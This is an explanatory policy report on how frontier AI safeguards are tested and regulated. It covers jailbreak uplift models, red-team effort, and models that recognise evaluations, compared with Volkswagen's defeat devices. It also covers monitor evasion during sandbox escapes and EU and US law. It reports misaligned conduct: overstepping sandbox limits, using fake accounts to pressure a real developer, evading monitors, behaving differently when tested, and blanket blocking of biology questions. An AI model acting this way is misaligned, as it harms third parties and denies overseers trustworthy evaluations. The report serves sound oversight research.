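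The simulation assumes that a public jailbreak would not attract more attackers, which seems optimistic. It also depends on the harm being slow. If someone with a universal jailbreak could do serious damage in a few days, a response within a month would come too late, and the paper leaves that problem open. The method therefore suits biological weapons better than cyberattacks.

### How many attackers, and how persistent?

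In the worked example, 20 of the 30 additional deaths come from the two people a year who are willing to spend 48 weeks. If there were four such people, and correspondingly fewer who gave up early, additional deaths would rise to 50 and the model would be at the limit. The decision to release it therefore depends on whether experts think two or four very persistent people a year will try to kill a thousand others, and nobody has good data on that.

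Researchers can at least collect expert guesses systematically. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters about self-spreading malicious software. Respondents considered a scenario in which AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite methods of attack. With that capability widely available, their median estimate of annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. A range that wide helps in deciding whether to worry at all, but it would not settle a case close to T.

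Developers also record the misuse they catch. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. Such records give a minimum for the number of attempts, but they omit the people the company failed to notice, who are the ones a safeguard evaluation most needs to count.

A developer can respond to uncertainty by choosing pessimistic figures. Doubling both the number of attempts and the deaths per attack would raise the uplift in the example from 30 to 120, and the AI model would fail. Clymer and colleagues worry that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly. They call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is more helpful than none. That seems right, mainly because developers who use it have to write down guesses they would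 otherwise leave unstated.

### Is the red team a fair stand-in?

The safety case depends on individual testers being better at evading safeguards than individual novices. Paying skilled people well should achieve that, but there are far more users than testers. If one person in 1,000 could find a universal jailbreak in a day, a red team of 20 would have only a 2% chance of including such a person. About ten of the 10,000 people who might try after release would be able to find one, and any of them could publish it for novices to copy.

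The paper proposes continuous testing to address this. The developer also pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price drops to what a novice might pay. This helps with jailbreaks that people sell or post openly, but not with those that a small group keeps to itself.

The case also assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as in use, which is doubtful if the model can detect that it is being tested.

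### Setting T

Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring T in expected deaths or financial damage, but they do not settle on a unit or propose a value. They leave the developer to turn a phrase such as "low risk" from its safety framework into a number. Judging by the building-code survey that May cites, few officials would be comfortable doing this in public.

Developers have not been keen either. Anthropic rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons as "low" in its August 2026 risk report, according to an article on Webull. The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that the report treats these weapons less formally than it treats misalignment, the danger that an AI system itself pursues harmful goals.

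Even with an agreed number, the result depends on what the developer compares its model with. Suppose a rival releases an equally capable model with no safeguards. An attacker who can't get help from the guarded model will use the other one, so expected deaths rise to 456 whether or not the guarded model is on the market. The guarded model adds no expected deaths to that new baseline, so it would pass at any value of T, even though its developer hasn't improved it. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies already measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

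Anthropic has faced the same problem in its own policy. It used to commit to keeping the risk from its models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. The 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, on the grounds that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. A regulator could avoid a shifting baseline by fixing it at a date before any such model existed. This would hold every developer to the same standard, but it would also credit a careful developer's safeguards with preventing harm that a careless rival's model now makes possible.

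### How many hours it takes

The best-known measurements come from the Institute, whose staff pose as attackers. By December 2025 they had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested, and the answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The effort varied enormously, as the UK AI Security Institute reports:

| Comparison | Less protected | More protected |
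|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Other harmful requests against biological ones | 10 minutes | 5 hours |

The second row comes from *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a summary of a talk by an Institute staff member. Davies also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

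The forty-fold improvement in the first row is real progress, and it followed work by several companies on extra layers of safeguards. The Institute found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. But each figure describes only the best-defended subject or a particular pair of models. Basic jailbreaks worked on other recent systems, and some answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

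Seven hours of an expert's time is also hard to interpret on its own. Suppose a novice would need 20 times as long, or 140 hours, which is three and a half working weeks. In the invented example, anyone who gives up after three weeks would make no progress. But a universal jailbreak works for request after request, so a more patient attacker spends this time only once, instead of losing three weeks for every week of progress. Someone with 48 weeks would have more than 44 left, and a chance of success close to 10% rather than 2%. Two such people a year would add nearly 180 expected deaths, more than three times the limit of 50. The safeguards would meet that limit only if the developer kept forcing the attacker to start again, by finding and closing the jailbreak or banning the user.

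The UK AI Security Institute adds that a model's compliance with a harmful request may not indicate risk, because the answers could be wrong or a novice might be unable to follow them. Hours of effort could therefore understate the protection as well as overstate it.

### Why 2026 figures are hard to compare

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it considered risky enough to need strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* describes the Institute's test of the cybersecurity safeguards. Within a few hours, testers had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days they had extended it to multi-step tasks, but they did not get the model to complete a long attack.

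The Institute warned against concluding from a comparison of "two days" with "seven hours" that safeguards had improved again. Its testers had little time, they had to adapt their methods to a new kind of task, and the subject was hacking rather than biology.

Even the definition of a successful safeguard is disputed. Anthropic announced that testing had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but CyberScoop noted that the company did not say whether testers had found partial ones. According to SecurityWeek, a hacker claimed soon after the launch to have jailbroken the model, and Anthropic denied that the result was a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed a scale for jailbreak severity and acknowledges that no agreed scale exists. Until one does, a developer can truthfully report "no universal jailbreaks" for a model that provides a good deal of dangerous information.

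Automation makes hours of human effort an even less stable unit of measurement. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack the classifiers that guard against biological weapons. It then gave an automated red-teaming system the same eight questions to try against the same three generations of classifiers, for 24 comparisons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that the system beat the best human entry in 23 of them and tied in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests had run for weeks or months.

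Both tests used the same classifiers, so the safeguards became easier to defeat only because the attacker had better tools. Anthropic can use the system to find weaknesses early, which is a substantial gain for defenders. But the roadmap gives no absolute scores, so the result does not show how much dangerous help either the people or the system obtained. The roadmap also omits the cost of running the system, which would help show whether a novice with $30,000 could afford something similar. In February, the UK AI Security Institute had announced its own automated method, which it says generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

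Open-weight models need a different kind of safeguard, because a developer can't monitor or patch a copy on someone else's computer. One option is to remove dangerous material from the training data. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that this worked well for models that deal with proteins and did little damage to their other abilities, but that further training could undo it. Open-weight models have also stayed close behind leading closed models. The Institute found that two recent ones matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Even if a leading model has strong safeguards, a similar capability may therefore be available without them in less than a year. The Institute argues that this delay is still valuable, because governments and companies can use it to prepare.

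### The price in false refusals

A figure for how well a safeguard stops misuse means little without a figure for false refusals, the harmless requests it blocks, because a model that refused every request would stop all misuse but be useless. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier flagged a request, a less capable model answered instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends this as a deliberate choice, on the grounds that the company would otherwise have had to delay the release by weeks or months.

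In August the company retrained the classifier and reported that these switches to the weaker model had fallen by about 85% in its tests. People could now ask about their symptoms or laboratory results and usually get an answer from Fable 5. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so professional biologists still could not use the model for research or drug development. Anthropic plans to give vetted researchers access through a separate route, which would make the identity checks part of the safeguard.

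Anthropic verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and on research with both good and bad uses. But it published no safety figure comparable to the 85%, such as the hours an attacker would need before and after the change. That comparison would have let outsiders judge how much protection, if any, the company gave up for the extra convenience.

### Keeping the safeguards switched on

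All these measurements apply only while the safeguard is running. Clymer and colleagues include a separate claim in their safety case that it is running. They support this claim with the developer's own commitments and the judgement that no outsider seems likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards.

Anthropic's experience shows why that is not enough. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that the company disclosed in August 2026. Its bioweapon classifiers did not run on 133 million chats by contractors between May 2025, when it first released models with them, and April 2026. No outsider had disabled them. The company fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, according to the article on Webull, but it accepted that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

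The contractors were a much smaller and better-known group than the public, so the added risk may have been slight. But a red team working on the public version of the model could have spent thousands of hours without finding this gap. Finding it required comparing where people were using the model with where the classifiers were running. That check needs no expertise in biology or jailbreaks, and is similar to a juice inspector checking that every batch went through the pasteuriser.

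## Diesel cars and AI models: products that recognise a test

Anthropic left its filters off for some users by mistake, but Volkswagen deliberately used software that detected when its diesel cars were being tested and turned down their pollution controls the rest of the time. By the company's count, about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

### How the software recognised the test

In an official emissions test, a car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed, published pattern of speeds, so the wheels turn but nobody steers. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told Volkswagen in a September 2015 notice that software in its diesel cars tracked the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the official test, the software ran the pollution controls fully. Otherwise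 it ran them less, and emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog, rose to between 10 and 40 times the legal level.

Volkswagen stood to gain from this because the controls require extra equipment or fuel. AEI, an American think tank, describes the two practical kinds. One sprays a mixture of urea and water into the exhaust to break down the NOx, which requires a tank, a pump and a supply of fluid. The other traps the NOx and burns it off with extra diesel. That diesel does not help move the car, so fuel economy and performance suffer.

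### The road tests of 2014

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid researchers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars on American roads. They put portable equipment in three cars and drove them on city streets, highways and hills in California. Their report came out in May 2014:

| Car | NOx on the road, compared with the US limit |
|---|---|
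| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit, except on hilly rural roads |

Both Volkswagens met the limit on rollers in a California state laboratory. The BMW showed that a diesel could mostly stay within the limit on the same kinds of road.

The researchers had found a discrepancy but had not shown that Volkswagen was cheating. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update that did little to help. It admitted cheating in September 2015, after EPA and California refused to approve its 2016 diesels without a proper explanation. EPA's first notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States. By then Volkswagen had evaded the standard for seven years, according to The Regulatory Review.

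### Why a fixed test invites this

Coglianese argues in The Regulatory Review that a performance-based standard is only as good as the regulator's ability to monitor the outcome. EPA wanted clean air on the road but measured exhaust in a laboratory, so anything that lowered the laboratory reading satisfied the test, whether or not it made the air cleaner. When the test procedure is fixed and public, engineers also know exactly which conditions matter. Coglianese compares this with "teaching to the test" in schools, where pupils learn how to score well at the expense of deeper knowledge.

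American law already banned such "defeat devices". But the laboratory test checked whether a car met the emissions limit, and a car with a good defeat device passed. The ban let EPA punish Volkswagen after others had exposed the difference between its cars' emissions in the laboratory and on the road, but it gave the agency no way of finding the device.

EPA had also dealt with a similar case before. In the 1990s, makers of heavy truck engines had to pass a laboratory test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. Their engines passed, but after a while on the road the onboard computers allegedly changed the fuel mix to make the engines more responsive, which increased pollution. EPA sued in 1998. The manufacturers denied using defeat devices but settled for $83 million, then the largest settlement EPA had collected in an enforcement action, according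 to Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation. EPA still continued to rely on laboratory tests to approve cars.

### Europe moves the test onto the road

European laboratory tests had the same weakness, and other companies' cars also emitted much more on the road than in the laboratory. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation estimated that modern diesels emitted about seven times Europe's newest NOx limit in real driving. Not all of this excess was due to fraud, because a manufacturer could stay within the rules, or close to them, by designing an engine that was clean in the narrow range of conditions the laboratory used.

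From September 2017, new models in the European Union also had to pass a test on public roads, lasting roughly 90 to 120 minutes, in which portable equipment measured the exhaust. Two years later, the requirement covered all new cars. The limit was 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, but regulators at first let cars emit 2.1 times as much on the road, or 168 milligrams, partly because portable equipment is less precise. They later cut the multiple to 1.43, and then to 1.1 for new models from September 2023.

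In 2019 the German motoring club ADAC reported that diesels approved under the first version of the road test emitted on average about three-quarters less NOx than earlier diesels built to the same basic limit. Some of that drop may reflect better technology that was coming anyway, but manufacturers had little reason to use it while cars only had to pass a laboratory test.

A road test is much harder to recognise because traffic, weather and hills differ every time. But the test only covers certain conditions, such as a range of temperatures, so a manufacturer can still neglect how the car performs outside them.

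### Testing whether an AI model stays within its limits

Many frontier AI models now work as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own by running programs and using files and accounts. Developers want an agent to use only what its user has authorised, and they often test this in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what the model can reach.

In November 2026 Anthropic reported results for Claude Mythos 5.2 from a sandbox it had weakened so that the model could get out if it tried. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from the new model as low.

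Anthropic added that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than its other recent models, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same tendency in a pre-release version. The model considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs of one AISI test, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Institute's findings.

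Anthropic had left a way out of the sandbox, which many everyday tasks would not offer, so the 3.1% is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5.2 exceeds its limits in ordinary work. The figure is most useful for comparing models on the same scenarios, and a fall from 39% to 3.1% is large. But the comparison is unfair if the newer model behaved better merely because it noticed the test.

### How much could recognition hide?

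Suppose a model recognises a share s of its tests and behaves perfectly in all of them. In the rest, it misbehaves at the same rate, p, as it would in similar situations in real use. The test will then show a rate of

measured rate = (1 − s) × p

so p is the measured rate divided by (1 − s). For Mythos 5.2's 3.1%, this gives:

| Share of tests recognised | Implied rate in similar real situations |
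|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 43% | 5.4% |
| 96% | 78% |

The 43% comes from Anthropic's study of transcripts from a separate behavioural audit. An investigator examined the model's internal workings, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

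The last row is an extreme case. It combines figures from two different tests and assumes that whenever a model had a passing thought about an evaluation, it fully recognised the test and then behaved perfectly. People would probably soon notice a model that broke its limits in 78% of comparable real situations. Still, the table shows that a low measured rate can guarantee little when models often recognise tests and nobody knows how this affects their behaviour.

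Recognising the test could alone explain the improvement over Mythos 5 only if it suppressed about 92% of the older model's misbehaviour. That seems unlikely if awareness shaped choices in only 43% of audits. Opus 5.5 also scored almost as well in the sandbox, although its measured awareness was lower, at 36%. Better training is therefore the more likely main cause, although the audit results may not apply to the sandbox. Anthropic also acknowledges in its *Risk Report* (2026) that awareness of tests may be more common than it believes.

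Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of training or because they suspect they are being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

### Recognising a test and behaving differently

A model can consider the possibility of a test, dismiss it and carry on as before. It can also suspect a test so often that the suspicion makes no difference. Volkswagen's software was dangerous because it almost never confused a laboratory with a road. Mythos 5.2 could use its suspicion to behave well in tests and badly in use if it had the same thought in 5% of real jobs, but hardly if it had it in 90%. The 96% figure covers only test runs, so it does not show which case is closer to the truth.

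An experiment on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gives more direct evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic suppressed a pattern of internal activity associated with being in a test. According to Longterm Wiki, the share of cases in which the model voiced awareness of a test fell from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. The original test had therefore made the model look somewhat better than it was. The rise was modest, however, and reduced awareness may not account for all of it, because suppressing one pattern may disturb others.

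Awareness of a test can also make behaviour worse. In July 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

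Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the exercise in simulations. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Such an excuse makes a bad test result look less serious than it is. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think nothing is real.

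Awareness could therefore raise or lower the measured rate. If signs of a test make a model behave well, it will look safer than it is. If signs of a simulation make it take risks, it could look more dangerous than it is, but only if it can reliably tell simulations from real use, which Mythos 5 could not.

### A defeat device that nobody designed

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise the test, so investigators could look for the code and prosecutors could ask who had ordered it. An AI model can acquire the same ability without anyone intending it. OpenAI found that reasoning about the situation, including whether it was an evaluation, increased as it trained o3 and later models to be more capable, although it had not set out to teach them this.

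The ability to recognise a test may come with general competence. A model that can find a subtle error in a program can also detect that a supposed company has no customers, or that an email address looks made up. Training could also reinforce it. If graders penalise only the misbehaviour they notice, a model that can detect when they are checking will tend to score better.

Test recognition has become more common as models have improved. Hobbhahn, who studies deceptive behaviour in AI, says in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that evaluators first saw unprompted test recognition in Claude Sonnet 3.7, which mentioned being tested in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. He later measured a rate of 20.6%. These rates come from different tests than AISI's 96%, so together they show the direction of change but do not form a single trend line.

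A ban on defeat devices would do little for AI models, because a developer may not have deliberately made its model recognise tests, and an honest developer can be misled by its own tests. Regulators could still require developers to measure how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. cheema complains that Anthropic measures how often test awareness occurs but offers little or no estimate of its effect on Mythos 5.2.

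### Making tests more realistic

The closest equivalent to Europe's road test is to build evaluations from real work. OpenAI has done this with data from real use of its models, and found that they recognised they were being tested at rates "far lower" than in its usual tests before release, Longterm Wiki reports. The tests also exposed a fault that training had introduced into GPT-5.1. A tool that returns implausible data can reveal to a model that it is being tested, as AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) points out.

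But AI tests can't always be as realistic as road tests of cars. A dirty diesel does little additional harm during a two-hour test drive, but an agent with a real internet connection and a real target can do serious harm, as AISI's exercise showed. AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard in its hacking tests. The rare disasters that evaluators care about most are also the hardest to stage convincingly, because even a person would find an unguarded password to a power station suspicious.

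Telling a model that a test is a simulation does not make the test safe either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

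### Monitoring models in use

Monitoring a product in real use removes the need for a test that imitates real use. This is verification in the strict sense, and it is how the university researchers caught Volkswagen. For an AI agent, the monitor is typically another frontier model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

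AISI tested how well this works by instructing models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网 reports. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused the instruction. The monitor still caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated steps.

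Anthropic's 3.1% is how often the model went outside its sandbox during a task, while AISI's figure is how often it did so without being caught when told to try. A model could rarely break its limits but be very good at hiding it when it does. The risk in use depends on both rates, so a developer that reports only the first gives an incomplete picture of that risk.

Reading a model's reasoning helps, but models increasingly solve problems without writing it down. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models in the same test could only solve problems this way if they would take the student about six minutes or less. OpenAI has also found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning once they know they are being monitored, so monitoring can itself become a test that the model recognises.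 *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

Developers can also search old records. Anthropic first found three of its four hacking incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as serious. The wider search is reassuring about past incidents, but it came months too late to prevent the one in January.

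### Looking inside the model

A mechanic who suspects a defeat device can read the engine's software. Nobody can read a large AI model in the same way, but researchers can look for patterns of internal activity associated with suspecting a test, which can reveal awareness that the model never puts into words. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always say when it was aware of a test, and that its internal activity during reckless acts indicated that it knew it was transgressing.

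Anthropic suppressed such a pattern in Sonnet 4.5 and ran the test again. This method comes closest to the comparison that exposed Volkswagen, because it examines the same product with and without the signs of a test. It is the most promising way to learn how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, as well as how often recognition happens. But researchers have to find the right pattern first. If they suppress only part of it, the model may still recognise the test and the result will look better than it should.

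Each method covers some of what the others miss. A low rate of misbehaviour measured once in a single sandbox is much weaker evidence than a rate that stays low in tests the model rarely recognises, stays low when researchers suppress that recognition, and matches what monitoring finds in use.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

A test that a model can recognise is still useful when the model fails it. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

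OpenAI applied a performance-based standard to its own product and, because of the result, did not go ahead with a planned release. No law had set the standard, and OpenAI both ran the tests and decided what counted as failure. EPA, by contrast, could hold back Volkswagen's 2016 diesels without Volkswagen's agreement.

The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's standard had some force. It is less evidence about whether the standard was high enough, which outsiders could judge only by seeing the pass mark and the results. A company can also relax its own standard when a competitor gets ahead. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

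As with England's fire tests for cladding, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved even though it had the chance to notice it was being tested. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. If OpenAI trained it on scenarios like those GPT-6.1 Astra failed, a better score could mean that it behaves better or that it has learned to recognise such scenarios. OpenAI would need unfamiliar scenarios and records from real use to find out which.

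## What AI laws in the European Union and the United States require

No law required OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but these mostly require developers to write their own safety plans. Only the EU gives an authority clear grounds to act against a developer that follows a weak plan.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and finds the same four duties in all of them. A developer must write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks of its models and take steps to reduce those risks. The texts are similar partly because the same few companies and experts helped shape them. CSIS also finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while the bills closest to what companies were already doing became law.

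Each law combines different types of rule:

| Clause | Key requirement | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, testing | Evaluate the model with methods "reflecting the state of the art" | Management-based |
| EU AI Act, risk | "Assess and mitigate" systemic risks | Management-based |
| EU AI Act, security | An "adequate" level of cybersecurity | Performance-based, with no number |
| EU Code of Practice, release | Go ahead only if the risks are "acceptable" | Performance-based, but the developer proposes the level |
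| EU Code of Practice, safeguards | "Sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" | Performance-based, with no number |
| EU Code of Practice, incidents | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Prescriptive |
| California and New York, framework | Describe an approach to catastrophic risk, publish it and comply with it | Management-based |
| California and Illinois, incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Prescriptive |
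| New York, incidents | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Prescriptive |
| Illinois, evaluation | Have an outside body evaluate the model | Prescriptive |

### The European Union: "acceptable" risk

The EU's 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The European Commission can also designate models trained with fewer operations. The American laws set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and their main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. CSIS cites a list by the research group Epoch AI that had only three models above the American threshold in May 2026. All three date from 2025, so the list probably misses newer models whose developers don't disclose how much computing they used.

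Under Article 55 of the Act, developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The article doesn't specify how much testing developers must do or how strong their safeguards must be. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 adds some detail. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

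That chapter requires a developer to define tiers of risk in measurable terms, based mainly on what its models can do. The developer must explain how it will decide whether the risk is acceptable, allow a safety margin, and go ahead only if the model passes. FDA's juice rule has the same structure, but FDA set the number itself. Under the Code, each developer proposes its own criteria, and the Commission's AI Office can challenge them.

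The developer files its framework and a report on each model with the AI Office. The report must justify the claim that the model's risks are acceptable and state what conditions would invalidate that justification. This is close to a safety case, and it gives officials more specific claims to dispute than a general promise to manage risk would.

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, call for stronger safeguards, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

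### California: a published plan

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to subjects that include thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, safeguards, security and the use of outside assessors. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

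The law does not require the safeguards to bring this risk below any particular level. It mentions adequacy only in requiring the framework to describe how the developer reviews the adequacy of its own safeguards before a release.

With each new model, a large developer must publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risk. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in under half an hour, though it could be penalised for several violations.

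*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains the reasoning behind this light approach. Because AI changes quickly, legislators risk locking in rules that don't work if they act early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws by trusting companies to design their own precautions and having government bodies verify the companies' claims. According to Ziosi, California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be, among other choices about carrying out the law. The level of detail matters a great deal because officials can't verify vague claims.

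SB 53 may also matter in lawsuits not brought by the attorney general. OpenAI faces a class action over its models' hack of the AI company Hugging Face. The plaintiffs are suing under a computer fraud law but cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't defend itself by saying the model acted autonomously, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

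### New York and Illinois: what the drafts lost and kept

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version banned releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". This was a performance-based standard, although a loose one that a court would have had to interpret. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, she and the legislature's leaders agreed to amendments that removed the ban and replaced most of the text with language modelled on SB 53.

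In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which also had an "unreasonable risk" test and required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Both states' legislatures have therefore passed an outcome standard for frontier AI, but neither standard became law.

New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It differs from California's SB 53 mainly in its shorter deadline for reporting incidents and its penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and publish annual reports.

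Illinois approved its own law, SB 315, in 2026. According to CSIS, it has a similar framework requirement and defines catastrophe the same way, as at least 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The main difference is that Illinois requires an outside evaluation. Drafts in California and New York had also required one, but legislators removed the requirement after industry opposed it. The evaluator gives Illinois a source of information besides the developer, but the developer still decides how safe its models must be.

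### A weak framework that the developer follows

Suppose a developer's framework says that before each release, three employees will spend an afternoon trying to get the model to help with a biological weapon, and that the company will release the model if none of them finds a universal jailbreak. The framework covers every subject the law lists, the employees carry out the test, and the company reports the result honestly. The UK AI Security Institute's experts needed more than seven hours to break one well-protected model, so these employees could easily miss a serious weakness.

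In California, the attorney general could sue if the framework left out a required subject or if the company ignored its own plan. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the company could break it by claiming that an afternoon's testing had shown the risk to be negligible. If the company only described the test and the result, the attorney general would have no clear case.

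If a rival promises 1,000 hours of expert testing and does only 900, it violates the law even though its model is far better tested. TSA's pipeline rule has the same weakness. Publishing the frameworks provides some protection because customers and journalists can compare them, but they would need to know enough about red-teaming to see the difference.

New York's attorney general will be in much the same position from January 2027, although the new office could draw attention to weak practices in its reports. In Illinois, the outside evaluator may find the weakness in the model that the employees missed, which would embarrass the developer and might lead it to improve its plan. But state laws on safety frameworks "do not guarantee that frameworks meet a standard of adequacy", according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible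 Innovation.

The EU could do much more. The AI Office could ask why an afternoon of testing is enough, and the company would struggle to call its method state of the art. The Commission could then test the model. If the tests raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, it could call for better safeguards and fine the company for refusing. The Commission would have a harder case if the company had hired good testers for two weeks, because it would have to argue that two weeks was too little, with no number in the Act or the Code to support that claim.

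### The federal government: voluntary tests and unpublished criteria

The United States has no federal law of this kind. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of software flaws, and the White House then considered requiring a review of models before release. Its economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, spoke of releasing models only "after they've been proven safe". The executive order that followed on 2 June set up only a voluntary framework. According to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), companies may submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release, and the framework includes a classified threshold.

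Ten days after the order, the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable, CSIS reports. Anthropic had to withdraw both models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). ARI says the administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria".

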